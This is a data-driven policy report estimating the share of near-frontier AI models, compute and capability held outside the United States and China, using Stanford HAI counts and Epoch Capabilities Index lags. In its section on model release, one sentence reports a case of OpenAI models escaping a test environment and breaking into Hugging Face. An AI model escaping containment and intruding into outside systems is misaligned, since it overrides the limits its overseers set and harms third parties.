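# How Much Near-Frontier AI Capability Lies Outside the United States and China

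## What is being measured, and why it matters to a US–China agreement

Large AI models are general-purpose computer systems that write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. Most of the strongest come from companies in the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, describes the two countries as "far ahead of everyone else" in its overview *Geopolitics of AI*. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit AI development, would the limits cover nearly every developer that matters, or only some?

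How much a US–China agreement can cover depends on the outside share, which is the fraction of a stated quantity (models, computing power, chips, downloads) that belongs to other countries. An agreement that binds only the United States and China can cover at most what falls under their jurisdiction. If each government's law reaches everything that a counting rule assigns to its country, the agreement's coverage is one minus the outside share.

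The share of near-frontier AI capability outside the United States and China varies with the measure used. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) made a similar point in the second half of 2026, when it asked who was winning the AI race and answered that it "depends on what you measure". Developers outside the two countries include Mistral AI in France, Cohere in Canada, the German Soofi project, LG AI Research and Naver in South Korea, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

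### US–China talks as of December 2026

The US and Chinese governments have announced no agreement that limits AI development. They have an official dialogue, a channel for warning each other about incidents and a loosely worded understanding about military use.

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first talks on AI during the latest round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit that week, and when it ended both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up the incident channel. The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not just for machines far beyond human ability, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)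 explains, and the Chinese text uses "AI" in the same places. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

In November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, according to the same report, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its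 own in major military operations. The next meeting, according to the same article, is in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

These terms do not limit how much computing power a company may use, how capable its models may be, or what it may release. A two-party agreement on AI development is therefore still hypothetical, and the two countries are still competing while they talk. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

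In *中美建立AI对话机制意义深远* (2026), a Chinese-language opinion column in Caixin, Chen Changhua argued that no meaningful standard for regulating AI is possible without US–China cooperation, and that neither country will slow down alone. If so, cooperation between the two is necessary, but whether it is sufficient depends partly on how much near-frontier AI capability lies elsewhere.

### How a large model is made

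Large AI models depend on specialized chips, which Nvidia and a few other companies design and buyers install by the thousand in data centers. Chips are physical goods, so they leave traces in customs records and company accounts. Because they differ greatly in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated performance of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, so a chip rated at twice the H100's speed counts as two. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The conversion leaves out memory, networking and software, which also affect how much useful work a chip does.

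With the chips in place, a developer can carry out a training run. The model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Software feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and rewards it for solving problems correctly.

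Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all of this takes, and the unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers). Anyone who knows the hardware can work it out roughly:

training compute ≈ number of chips × rated operations per second per chip × fraction of the rated speed achieved × seconds of training

An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If 10,000 of them achieve 40% of that rating for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while a chip's rating is a speed, in FLOP per second. The number of chips a developer holds limits how much training it could do in a given time, but isn't enough to work out how much it did, since the same chips also run finished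 models for customers.

Training compute is an input too. Two developers can use the same amount and get models of quite different quality because their data and methods differ. A developer can also start from weights that someone else has released and train them a little further. This derived model may be far more capable than you would expect from the compute its developer used.

The training run produces a file of weights. People can then test the model on problems in mathematics, programming and other fields and turn the results into a score. Several of the terms used to compare countries are based on such scores. The frontier is the highest capability score reached by any publicly known model at a given date. If a laboratory has a stronger model that it has not disclosed, that model does not count, and everyone else is further behind than the figures indicate.

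Lag is the number of months between the release of the first model to reach a given score and the release of a later model that matches it. Suppose model A is the first to score 140, in January, and model B from another developer reaches 140 in October. Model B's lag is nine months. Model A's developer may have reached 150 by then, and the nine-month lag does not mean that model B's developer will reach 150 nine months after that, or ever.

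A model is frontier-adjacent if its lag is 12 months or less. Model B qualifies with a cutoff of 12 or 18 months, but not with a cutoff of six. Because the 12-month cutoff is arbitrary, any result that depends on it should be reported alongside the results for six and 18 months.

The last stage is release. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer can cut off a customer of a hosted model but cannot recall copies of an open-weight one, and those copies cross borders easily. In one example from CEPA, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the model that worked for the clean-up was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai.

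When a model is published, download logs provide evidence of how often it is copied, which may be very different from how much it is used. One person can download a model many times and never run it, while a company can serve millions of people from a single download.

### What goes into a share

A share of AI capability needs a defined numerator and denominator, a date, and a rule for assigning what is counted to countries. If any of these is missing, the figure can be read in several ways.

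Of the 27 most capable language models ranked by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in October 2026, 16 were American, nine were Chinese and two came from elsewhere, according to Chen's column in Caixin. That is an outside share of about 7%. Because the list is short, replacing one American or Chinese model with an outside one would raise the share to 11%. The measure also ignores rank, so the model in 27th place counts as much as the one in first, although Chen adds that the top few all came from American companies.

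In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, more than twice its share for models. The two figures can both be right because one measures computing capacity and the other measures models.

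Different ways of measuring a developer's share of AI development can give very different figures. In a hypothetical year, developers around the world release 50 models trained with a total of 10²⁷ FLOP. Developer X, in a third country, releases five small ones trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, which gives it 10% of the models but 1% of the training compute. The highest-scoring model comes from an American company.

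| Quantity | Developer X | World | X's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 1% |
| Models at the frontier | 0 | 1 | 0% |

In the same example, X's best model has a lag of ten months, and eight models worldwide have a lag of 12 months or less. X then has one of the eight frontier-adjacent models, or 12.5%. With a six-month cutoff, X's share goes back to zero.

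Which of these numbers a negotiator should care about depends on what the agreement would limit. If X is the only developer outside the two countries, a cap on total training compute would leave only 1% of the compute uncovered, but a rule that every frontier-adjacent model must pass safety tests would miss one model in eight.

Dates also matter because a share can fall while the quantity behind it grows. If X has 1% of the world's training compute and triples it the next year while the world total grows tenfold, X's share drops to 0.3%, yet X can train much larger models than before. The falling share does not reassure anyone worried about a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help with a serious cyberattack. It also matters whether a figure describes one year or an accumulated total. Epoch AI's 72% covers everything since 2022, so a sudden change in where chips are going would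 show up in it only slowly.

### Assigning chips and models to countries

The rule used to assign chips to countries is probably the most common reason figures mislead. A chip can be assigned by location (where it is), ownership (the home country of the company that owns it) or use (the home country of the developers who run work on it). If Microsoft owns a data center in Norway and rents its machines to a French developer, the chips are Norwegian by location, American by ownership and French by use. They count toward the share outside the United States and China by location or use, but not by ownership.

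Cases like this are common enough to change the totals. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's accumulated AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies, and they build in many countries. CEPA observes that European computing still depends on US hyperscalers. So part of the 18% located outside the United States and China is American-owned, and whether a two-party agreement would cover it depends on whether the agreement applies by location or by ownership. Governments have also begun to consider who uses the chips. AsiaOne reported that the American restrictions of November 2026 extend to chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power.

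Models can also be hard to assign to a country. Analysts usually go by the developer's home country, which works well enough when a company's headquarters and owner are in the same country. It works less well for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent. Derived models are even harder to assign. If a company in a third country downloads Chinese weights and trains them a little further, a count by developer puts the resulting model outside the United States and China, although nearly all the computing behind it was Chinese.

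## Counts of models by country

A common way to compare countries is to count the AI models each has produced. The usual source is the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), which counts each country's models using a list from Epoch AI. In the latest version, about 11% of the models released in 2025 came from outside the United States and China. The share was 9% in the version Stanford HAI first published, and it would be above 20% if Google DeepMind's models counted as British.

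### How a model gets on the list

As of June 2026, Epoch AI's database held 3,545 models. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it passes any one of these tests:

- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- Its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- It has more than a million monthly users.
- It was the best of its time at a task of real interest, usually as shown by a recognized benchmark (a standard test).
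- It has comparable historical importance.
- Epoch AI's staff judge it to be as notable as models that pass the other tests.

The cost test gets harder to pass as the record cost rises. If the record were $500 million, a model would have to cost $5 million to pass. The rules have also changed. An earlier version, in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, required only 1,000 citations and had no cost test.

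Epoch AI finds new models by following the news, announcements from the main laboratories and benchmark results, and by running an automated web search every week, according to its *AI Models*. It tries to add a release as prominent as GPT-4 within days, but a less prominent one can take months. These methods probably undercount models from countries whose developers get little press coverage abroad. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges that Epoch AI may overlook releases from countries that receive less coverage, and invites readers to report missing models.

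Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there. A model with authors in Canada and China adds one to each country's total. The totals can therefore add up to more than the number of models, so a country's share of them is a share of credits, not of models.

### South Korea's request and the 2025 figures

The 2026 AI Index came out on 13 April. The first version of its chapter on models, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), used a copy of Epoch AI's database from 12 February. It credited the United States with 50 notable models released in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. Of these 89 credits, eight (9%) were from outside the United States and China, or nine (10%) if Hong Kong is counted separately from China.

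The same chapter gives the year's total as 95 notable models, so at least six had no country on the chart. If exactly six were missing and all came from outside the United States and China, the outside share would have been 14 of 95, or 15%.

South Korea's science ministry thought the count was too low and asked Stanford HAI to check it. On 23 April the ministry announced that the Korean figure would rise from five to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). LG AI Research made four of the eight models, and Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud made one each. The ministry had an interest in the result because five of the eight came out of a government program to build Korean foundation models. But it was asking Stanford HAI to count models that already existed, and it described the problem as omissions, according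 to Digital Today (2026).

With three more Korean models and no other change, the outside share would be 11 of 92, or 12% (13% with Hong Kong outside China). Stanford HAI made the revision, but it also changed the other countries' figures. The current version, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), uses a copy of the database from 22 April and lists 59 credits for the United States, 35 for China, eight for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The outside share is now 12 of 107, or 11% (13 of 107, or 12%, with Hong Kong outside China).

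Correcting only the Korean row of the old table gives a figure that is slightly too high, because the United States also gained nine credits in those ten weeks and China gained five. The total number of credits rose by 18 but only seven models joined the list, so many of the new credits probably went to models that were already listed without a country.

The revision changed the share outside the United States and China by about two percentage points, a small change for a negotiator. It happened because one government noticed a gap and asked about it. Other countries' models may also have been missing without their governments asking about them.

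### The series since 2023

Earlier editions give comparable figures. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 61 notable models released in 2023 from the United States, 15 from China, eight from France and five from Germany. Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom had four each, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates three each, and Egypt two. For 2024, the next edition counted 40 from the United States, 15 from China, three from France, and one each from Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea.

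The table below counts Hong Kong as part of China.

| Year of release | Version | United States | China | Elsewhere | Outside share of credits | Notable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 edition | 61 | 15 | 33 | 30% | 89 |
| 2024 | 2025 edition | 40 | 15 | 7 | 11% | 61 |
| 2025 | 2026 edition, first version | 50 | 31 | 8 | 9% | 95 |
| 2025 | 2026 edition, revised | 59 | 36 | 12 | 11% | 102 |

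By these figures, the outside share fell by almost two-thirds between 2023 and 2024 and then barely changed. The 2023 figure may be too low, because the chart of countries is incomplete. The European Union and the United Kingdom together had 25 notable models that year, but France, Germany and the United Kingdom account for only 17 of them. Adding the missing eight would raise the outside share to 41 of 117, or 35%.

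The mix of countries outside the United States and China also changed. Europe's total, including the United Kingdom, fell from 25 in 2023 to three in 2024 and two in 2025. South Korea had none in the 2024 edition and now has eight of the 12 credits in this group.

Part of the fall may come from double counting. In 2023, universities made 36 of the 89 models, either alone or with a company, and university papers often have authors in several countries. There were at least 20 more country credits than models that year. In 2024, universities were involved in only five of the 61 models, and there was one more credit than there were models.

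Double counting can't explain all of the decline, though. A two-party agreement is most likely to miss models that no American or Chinese institution helped to make. In 2023, American institutions were credited with 61 of the 89 models and Chinese institutions with 15. Together they account for at most 76 models, if none had both, which leaves at least 13, or 15%, with neither. For 2025, the same calculation with the revised figures gives at least seven of 102. If the chart leaves out no countries, the maximum is 12, or 12%. That is below the minimum for 2023, so the share of these models on the list fell even after allowing for double counting.

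A harder problem is that the list has leaned toward companies in recent years. Academic work often takes years to collect thousands of citations, as Stanford HAI pointed out when it found no purely academic models for 2024, while a company can pass the cost test on the day it releases a model. Raising the citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000 and adding the cost test also favor companies. Since the largest AI companies are American and Chinese, some of the fall in other countries' share probably reflects how Epoch AI chooses models.

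### Past years keep changing

Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, so the totals for past years grow. For 2023, the total was 89 in the 2024 edition, 105 in the 2025 edition and 119 in the 2026 edition. For 2024, the total rose from 61 to 98 from one edition to the next.

The series is less certain than the table suggests. The 11% for 2024 is based on the first 61 models, and Epoch AI has since added a net 37. If each of those brought one credit, the outside share would be 7% if all were American or Chinese and 44% if none were. Neither extreme is likely, but models that took more than a year to reach the list may well come disproportionately from places that Epoch AI covers less thoroughly. The outside share appears flat from 2024 to 2025 but could easily turn out to have risen or fallen.

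Even whether the world total rose or fell from 2024 to 2025 is uncertain. The 2026 edition originally listed 98 notable models for 2024 and 95 for 2025, and its text described a decline. The revised edition lists 102 for 2025, which is an increase, but its text still describes a decline.

The first published figures for each year are the safest to compare, because Epoch AI had only a few months to find models before publishing each one. In those figures, the share of models from outside the United States and China was 30% for 2023, 11% for 2024 and 9% for 2025. The 2025 figure was later revised to 11%, but comparing that with the 11% first published for 2024 would set a corrected count against an uncorrected one.

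### Counting every model above a fixed size

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* avoids some of these problems by using a different list. It also draws on Epoch AI, but includes every model Epoch AI could find with training compute above 10²³ FLOP, whether or not the model is well known, well cited or state of the art.

The threshold is low by current standards. A developer with 100 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would reach it in about a month, and Our World in Data puts the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5,000 times as much compute as the threshold. A fixed threshold also gets easier to reach as chips improve. Many developers in third countries can therefore get models into this series that would not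 pass the notability tests, so the outside share should be larger than in Stanford HAI's counts.

Epoch AI also searched more widely for these models, looking through model repositories, benchmark results and non-English media, especially Chinese sources. That should reduce the bias toward English-speaking countries, although it may improve coverage of China more than coverage of South Korea or the Gulf states. Epoch AI may also have missed models from companies that don't disclose how much compute they used.

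The series is a running total since 2019. If third countries produced 30 of 100 models in the first year and ten of 100 in the second, their yearly share would fall from 30% to 10%, but their share of the running total would fall only to 20%. To see recent change, a reader has to subtract one year's total from the next. The figures for 2026, last updated on 13 May, are incomplete.

Our World in Data also describes its rule for assigning countries in two ways. According to one note on the page, a model belongs to the country of its authors' primary organization, which would give each model one country. According to another, a model can count toward several countries if its authors work at institutions in each. A joint French and American model counts once under the first rule and twice under the second, once for each country, so the share of models from outside the United States and China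 depends on which rule Our World in Data applied.

### Google DeepMind and Hong Kong

The choice of rule hardly affects which country most developers are assigned to, but Google DeepMind is the big exception. DeepMind began as a London company. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its American research team, Google Brain, in 2023. The combined laboratory makes Gemini, Google's main series of models.

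Epoch AI has assigned models from Google and DeepMind to countries in at least three ways. Its table of capability scores lists the models that DeepMind released before the merger, such as Gopher and Chinchilla, as British, and PaLM, from Google Research, as American. It lists the Gemini models under both countries. Epoch AI also states that every model at the frontier since 2023 was developed in the United States. That is true only if Google DeepMind counts as American, because Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score in the underlying data, which lists Google DeepMind as both American and British.

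Stanford HAI's counts also seem to treat Google DeepMind as American. Google has 14 notable models for 2025, including DeepMind's, while the United Kingdom has one credit in total. The stated rule doesn't clearly lead to this result, because many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in London, and whether they work at "an institution based in that country" depends on whether the institution is the laboratory or its parent company.

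The effect on the outside share is larger than that of any other choice in these counts:

| Treatment of Google's 14 models from 2025 | Outside credits | All credits | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American (as published) | 12 | 107 | 11% |
| American and British | 26 | 121 | 21% |
| British only | 26 | 107 | 24% |

These are upper limits, because some of the 14 may come from other parts of Google, and the one British credit may already belong to one of them. Still, counting a single company differently roughly doubles the outside share. Similarly, the 2024 figures list six Google models and do not include the United Kingdom, and crediting those six to both countries would raise the outside share from 11% to 19%.

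For an agreement between the United States and China, the American label is probably the right one. Google controls the laboratory and is subject to American law, so the US government could require it to follow the same limits in London as in California. The British label would matter more if the agreement covered only work done in the United States or China, because a London laboratory would then be outside it, whoever owned it.

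How Hong Kong is classified matters much less. It is part of China but has its own legal system, and Stanford HAI lists it separately. Its one credit in 2025 moves the outside share by about one percentage point. The line between Hong Kong and the mainland isn't always clear, since one organization with a notable model in 2025 was the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen Research Institute, which is in mainland China. If Beijing signed an agreement, the text would have to specify whether it applied in Hong Kong, and that would determine how to count the city.

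### Every model counts as one

A count by country gives one of Anthropic's leading models the same weight as a much smaller Korean one. South Korea had eight notable models in 2025 and Anthropic, an American company, had seven. But by Stanford HAI's own account, Anthropic had the best-performing model in the world in March 2026.

A country's count also depends on how its developers release models. Epoch AI prefers to list the largest version in a family, but it includes others if they are also notable. A company can add four to its country's total by releasing four distinct models in a year, but only one if it spends the same money on a single stronger model. OpenAI had 20 notable models in 2025, more than any country except the United States and China.

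Some notable models do not compete with the leading general-purpose systems. A model can qualify by being the best at one task, and one of Epoch AI's examples is GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. A third country could raise its count with excellent models for weather or medical images without getting closer to building a system that a US–China agreement would limit. But if a third country's only notable model in some year were as capable as the best American one, the agreement would have a serious gap, even though the share of notable models from outside the two countries would rise by only about one percentage point.

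## Capability scores and months behind the frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rates AI models on a single scale of capability. It shows how capable the best model from outside the United States and China is and how many months behind the frontier it was released, which a count of models does not. In the scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, that model is Mistral Medium 3.5, released by the French company Mistral AI in April 2026. OpenAI's o1 had reached the same level 16 months earlier. Mistral Medium 3.5 therefore counts as frontier-adjacent if the cutoff is 18 months behind the frontier, but not if it is 12 or six.

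### How the index puts different tests on one scale

No single benchmark can track models for long. New models get nearly everything right on old tests, old models get nearly everything wrong on new ones, and developers don't all run the same tests. The ECI addresses this with item response theory, a branch of statistics that schools also use to compare pupils who sit different exams.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has one unknown number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark has two, its difficulty *D* and its slope *α*, which is how sharply scores rise as capability rises. The formula that connects them is:

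expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A more capable model should score higher and a less capable one lower.

This makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 0.1, and model X scores 73% on A and 27% on B. By the formula, X is ten points above A's difficulty and ten points below B's, so B is 20 points harder than A. Now suppose model Y has taken only B, model Z has taken only A, and both score 50%. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, so Y is 20 points ahead of Z.

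Epoch AI does this for all models and benchmarks at once, finding the values that best fit all the results. According to Epoch AI, an August 2026 version of the index used more than 50 benchmarks and covered 168 models. The calculation uses only benchmark scores and ignores who made a model, when, and with how much computing power.

The fit determines the relative distances between models, but not where the scale starts or how large a point is. Epoch AI sets both by assigning a score of 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025). A model that scores 140 is halfway between them. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers helped to write. Epoch AI's *Overview*, however, describes the index itself as Epoch AI's independent product.

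The formula can also turn a gap in points back into predicted test results. Mistral Medium 3.5 scores 142.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model when it came out, scores 161.7. Epoch AI gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the formula predicts about 44% for the French model and 79% for the American one. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it predicts about 35% and 97%.

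According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points on the index corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's "time horizon" when the index launched. The time horizon, measured by the research group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. At that rate, 19 points is almost four doublings, or tasks about 14 times as long. The relationship may have changed, so this is only a rough estimate.

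### What the intervals mean

Epoch AI's current method gives Mistral Medium 3.5 a 90% credible interval of 139.7 to 145.3. This means that if the formula fairly describes how models perform, there is a 90% chance that the model's true capability lies in that range. The September analysis also refers to bootstrapping, which refits the index many times to randomly resampled data to see how much the scores move. Both approaches measure the uncertainty that comes from having few or inconsistent test results. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, has an interval of 140.5 to 157.8, which covers more than a year of progress at the frontier.

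Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval, because Epoch AI sets their scores by definition. Each other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

An interval doesn't account for errors that push all of a model's results in the same direction. If a developer trained a model on the questions in several popular benchmarks, the model's score would be too high, but its interval could still be narrow.

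### How far China is behind the United States

China is the natural comparison for third countries because a two-party agreement treats it as one of the two countries that matter. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every frontier model in that period was American, counting Google DeepMind as American. The September scores show the same pattern up to June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 162.5.

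Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average of daily gaps. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and counts the time since the best American score was last no more than one point higher. The gap therefore grows every day until a better Chinese model comes out. It peaked at 14 months just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4. In this report, lag is measured once, on the day a model is released, so it is usually shorter than Epoch's gap on a typical day.

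Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 became the first Chinese model to pass OpenAI's April 2025 model, o3, in January 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.3, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro first reached on 5 March. That is a lag of 4.4 months, so the best Chinese models are frontier-adjacent even with the six-month cutoff.

### The best models from other countries

The table below lists each model that was the best from outside the United States and China when it came out, starting in July 2023. All are from Mistral AI except Stable Beluga 2, which is from Stability AI, a British company. The scores are from September 2026. The gap is the number of points between each model and the best model available on the day it came out.

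| Model | Released | ECI | Best model at the time | Gap (points) | First to reach the score | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Beluga 2 | 20 Jul 2023 | 116.8 | GPT-4 (126.2) | 9.4 | GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023 | 4.2 or more |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 Dec 2023 | 118.0 | GPT-4 (126.2) | 8.2 | GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023 | 8.9 or more |
| Mistral Large | 26 Feb 2024 | 121.0 | GPT-4 (126.2) | 5.2 | GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023 | 11.5 |
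| Mixtral 8x22B | 17 Apr 2024 | 121.2 | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6) | 6.4 | GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023 | 13.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 24 Jul 2024 | 127.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 2.5 | GPT-4 Turbo, 9 Apr 2024 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 (update) | 18 Nov 2024 | 128.8 | o1-mini (136.6) | 7.9 | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | 135.3 | o3 (147.1) | 11.7 | o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 | 7.8 |
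| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 Apr 2026 | 142.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 19.2 | o1, 17 Dec 2024 | 16.3 |

For Mistral Medium 3.5, the gap is 161.7 − 142.5 = 19.2 points. From 17 December 2024 to 28 April 2026 is 497 days, or 16.3 months at 30.4 days per month.

The August scores do not include Mistral Medium 3.5, but they give nearly the same results for earlier models. The scores are 117.8 for Mixtral 8x7B, 120.9 for Mistral Large, 127.5 for Mistral Large 2 and 135.3 for Mistral Medium 3. The resulting gaps differ from those in the table by less than 0.3 points, and the lags are identical.

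The first two lags are minimums, because the index now leaves out models released before 2023. In an older version that included them, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, dated March 2022, scored slightly above Mixtral 8x7B, according to data published by Epoch AI. Measured from GPT-3.5, Mixtral's lag would be about 21 months, not nine. Epoch AI regards its scores for those early models as noisy, so the true figure is uncertain, but the series probably started further behind than the table shows.

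Third countries came closest to the frontier in mid-2024. Mistral Large 2 was 2.5 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, by the central estimates, better than any Chinese model. It stayed ahead of Chinese models for eight weeks, until Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B in September. Mistral AI had also been ahead of every Chinese developer from December 2023 to May 2024. In the summer of 2024, a negotiator who wanted to cover the two leading countries could reasonably have chosen the United States and France.

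By April 2026, Mistral AI had fallen well behind Chinese developers too. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 8.5 points below Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model at the time, and an Alibaba model had passed Medium 3.5's score nine months earlier.

Epoch AI's daily method allows a direct comparison of the two groups. Using the September scores, it puts China an average of about six months behind the United States up to mid-December 2025, and the best of the other countries about nine months behind. China's figure is lower than the published seven months because Epoch AI has since revised many scores. Extending the period to 1 September 2026 leaves China's average unchanged and raises the other countries' to about ten and a half months. The other countries were more than 19 months behind on the day before Mistral Medium 3.5 came out.

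### Points and months can disagree

Mistral Medium 3 was further behind the frontier in score than Mistral Large (11.7 points compared with 5.2) but less far behind in time (7.8 months compared with 11.5), because the frontier moves unevenly. GPT-4 led for 352 days, so a model could match it almost a year later and still be level with the best model available. After that, the lead changed about every seven weeks.

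Progress at the frontier has also sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by six points a year among ordinary models, and by 14 points a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. A 12-month lag now means being about 14 points behind, compared with six under the earlier trend.

An important advantage of measuring the gap in months is that the lag depends only on how the models rank. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the statistical assumptions behind the index determine the size of a point, much as with IQ, so equal gaps in points may not be equal gaps in ability. If so, the 19.2-point gap is hard to interpret, but stretching or squeezing the scale would not change the 16.3-month lag.

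Tiny differences in score can change the lag by months. Mistral Large 2 scores 0.1 points below GPT-4 Turbo. If it scored 0.1 points above, the first model to match it would be GPT-4o, and its lag would drop from 3.5 months to 2.4. The lag could also be as long as 16 months, because GPT-4 came out that much earlier and its interval, 120.8 to 130.1, includes Mistral Large 2's score. The claim that third countries were three months behind in 2024 is therefore weak.

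The result for Mistral Medium 3.5 is firmer. At the bottom of its score interval, o1 is still the first model to match it, and the lag is 16.3 months. At the top, the first match is o3, from 16 April 2025, and the lag is 12.4 months. If the other models' scores are about right, Mistral Medium 3.5 is outside the 12-month cutoff and within the 18-month one across the whole interval.

### The outside share of frontier-adjacent models

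The same scores can be used to calculate the share of frontier-adjacent models from third countries. The table counts every model in the September data by year of release. The 2026 figures run to 13 August, the date of the latest release in the data.

| Cutoff | Outside models, 2025 | Outside models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 of 42 | 0 of 27 |
| 12 months | 3 of 60 (5%) | 0 of 52 |
| 18 months | 3 of 60 (5%) | 1 of 58 (2%) |

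The three models from 2025 are Mistral Small 3.1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral Small, which lag the frontier by about ten, eight and nine months respectively. With the 12-month cutoff, the outside share therefore fell from 5% to zero in a year. This drop reflects only a few models, and one good release would reverse it.

Comparable figures for 2023 and 2024 would be misleading, because many of the lags from those years are minimums. But the share of all scored models that came from outside the United States and China also fell, from seven of 50 (14%) for 2023 to six of 62 (10%) for 2024, three of 60 (5%) for 2025 and one of 58 (2%) for 2026 so far.

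This analysis counts Google DeepMind as American. If it counted as British, third countries would have been at the frontier twice in 2025, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro for two weeks in the spring and then with Gemini 3 Pro for three weeks from 18 November. They would also have a model that meets the six-month cutoff, since Gemini 3.7 Flash, from August 2026, was 5.3 months behind the frontier. On a capability measure, third countries are either at the frontier or more than a year behind it, depending on how DeepMind is classified. As with the model counts, classifying it as American fits a two-party agreement better.

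A new model could quickly change these results. Based on the September scores, a model released in early December 2026 would need more than 147.1 points to meet the 18-month cutoff, about five more than Mistral Medium 3.5. It would need more than 153.1 points for the 12-month cutoff, a gain of about 11, and more than 161.7 for the six-month cutoff, a gain of about 19. Mistral AI gained seven points between Mistral Medium 3 and Mistral Medium 3.5, which took almost a year.

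### Models without a score

The index covers very few developers in third countries. The September data contain no model from Cohere in Canada and none from South Korea, Japan or India. The index therefore doesn't measure how good South Korea's eight notable models from 2025 are. The latest model in the data from a Gulf state is Falcon 2 11B, a small model that the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates released in May 2024. It scored 109.1, almost 20 points below the best model of that month.

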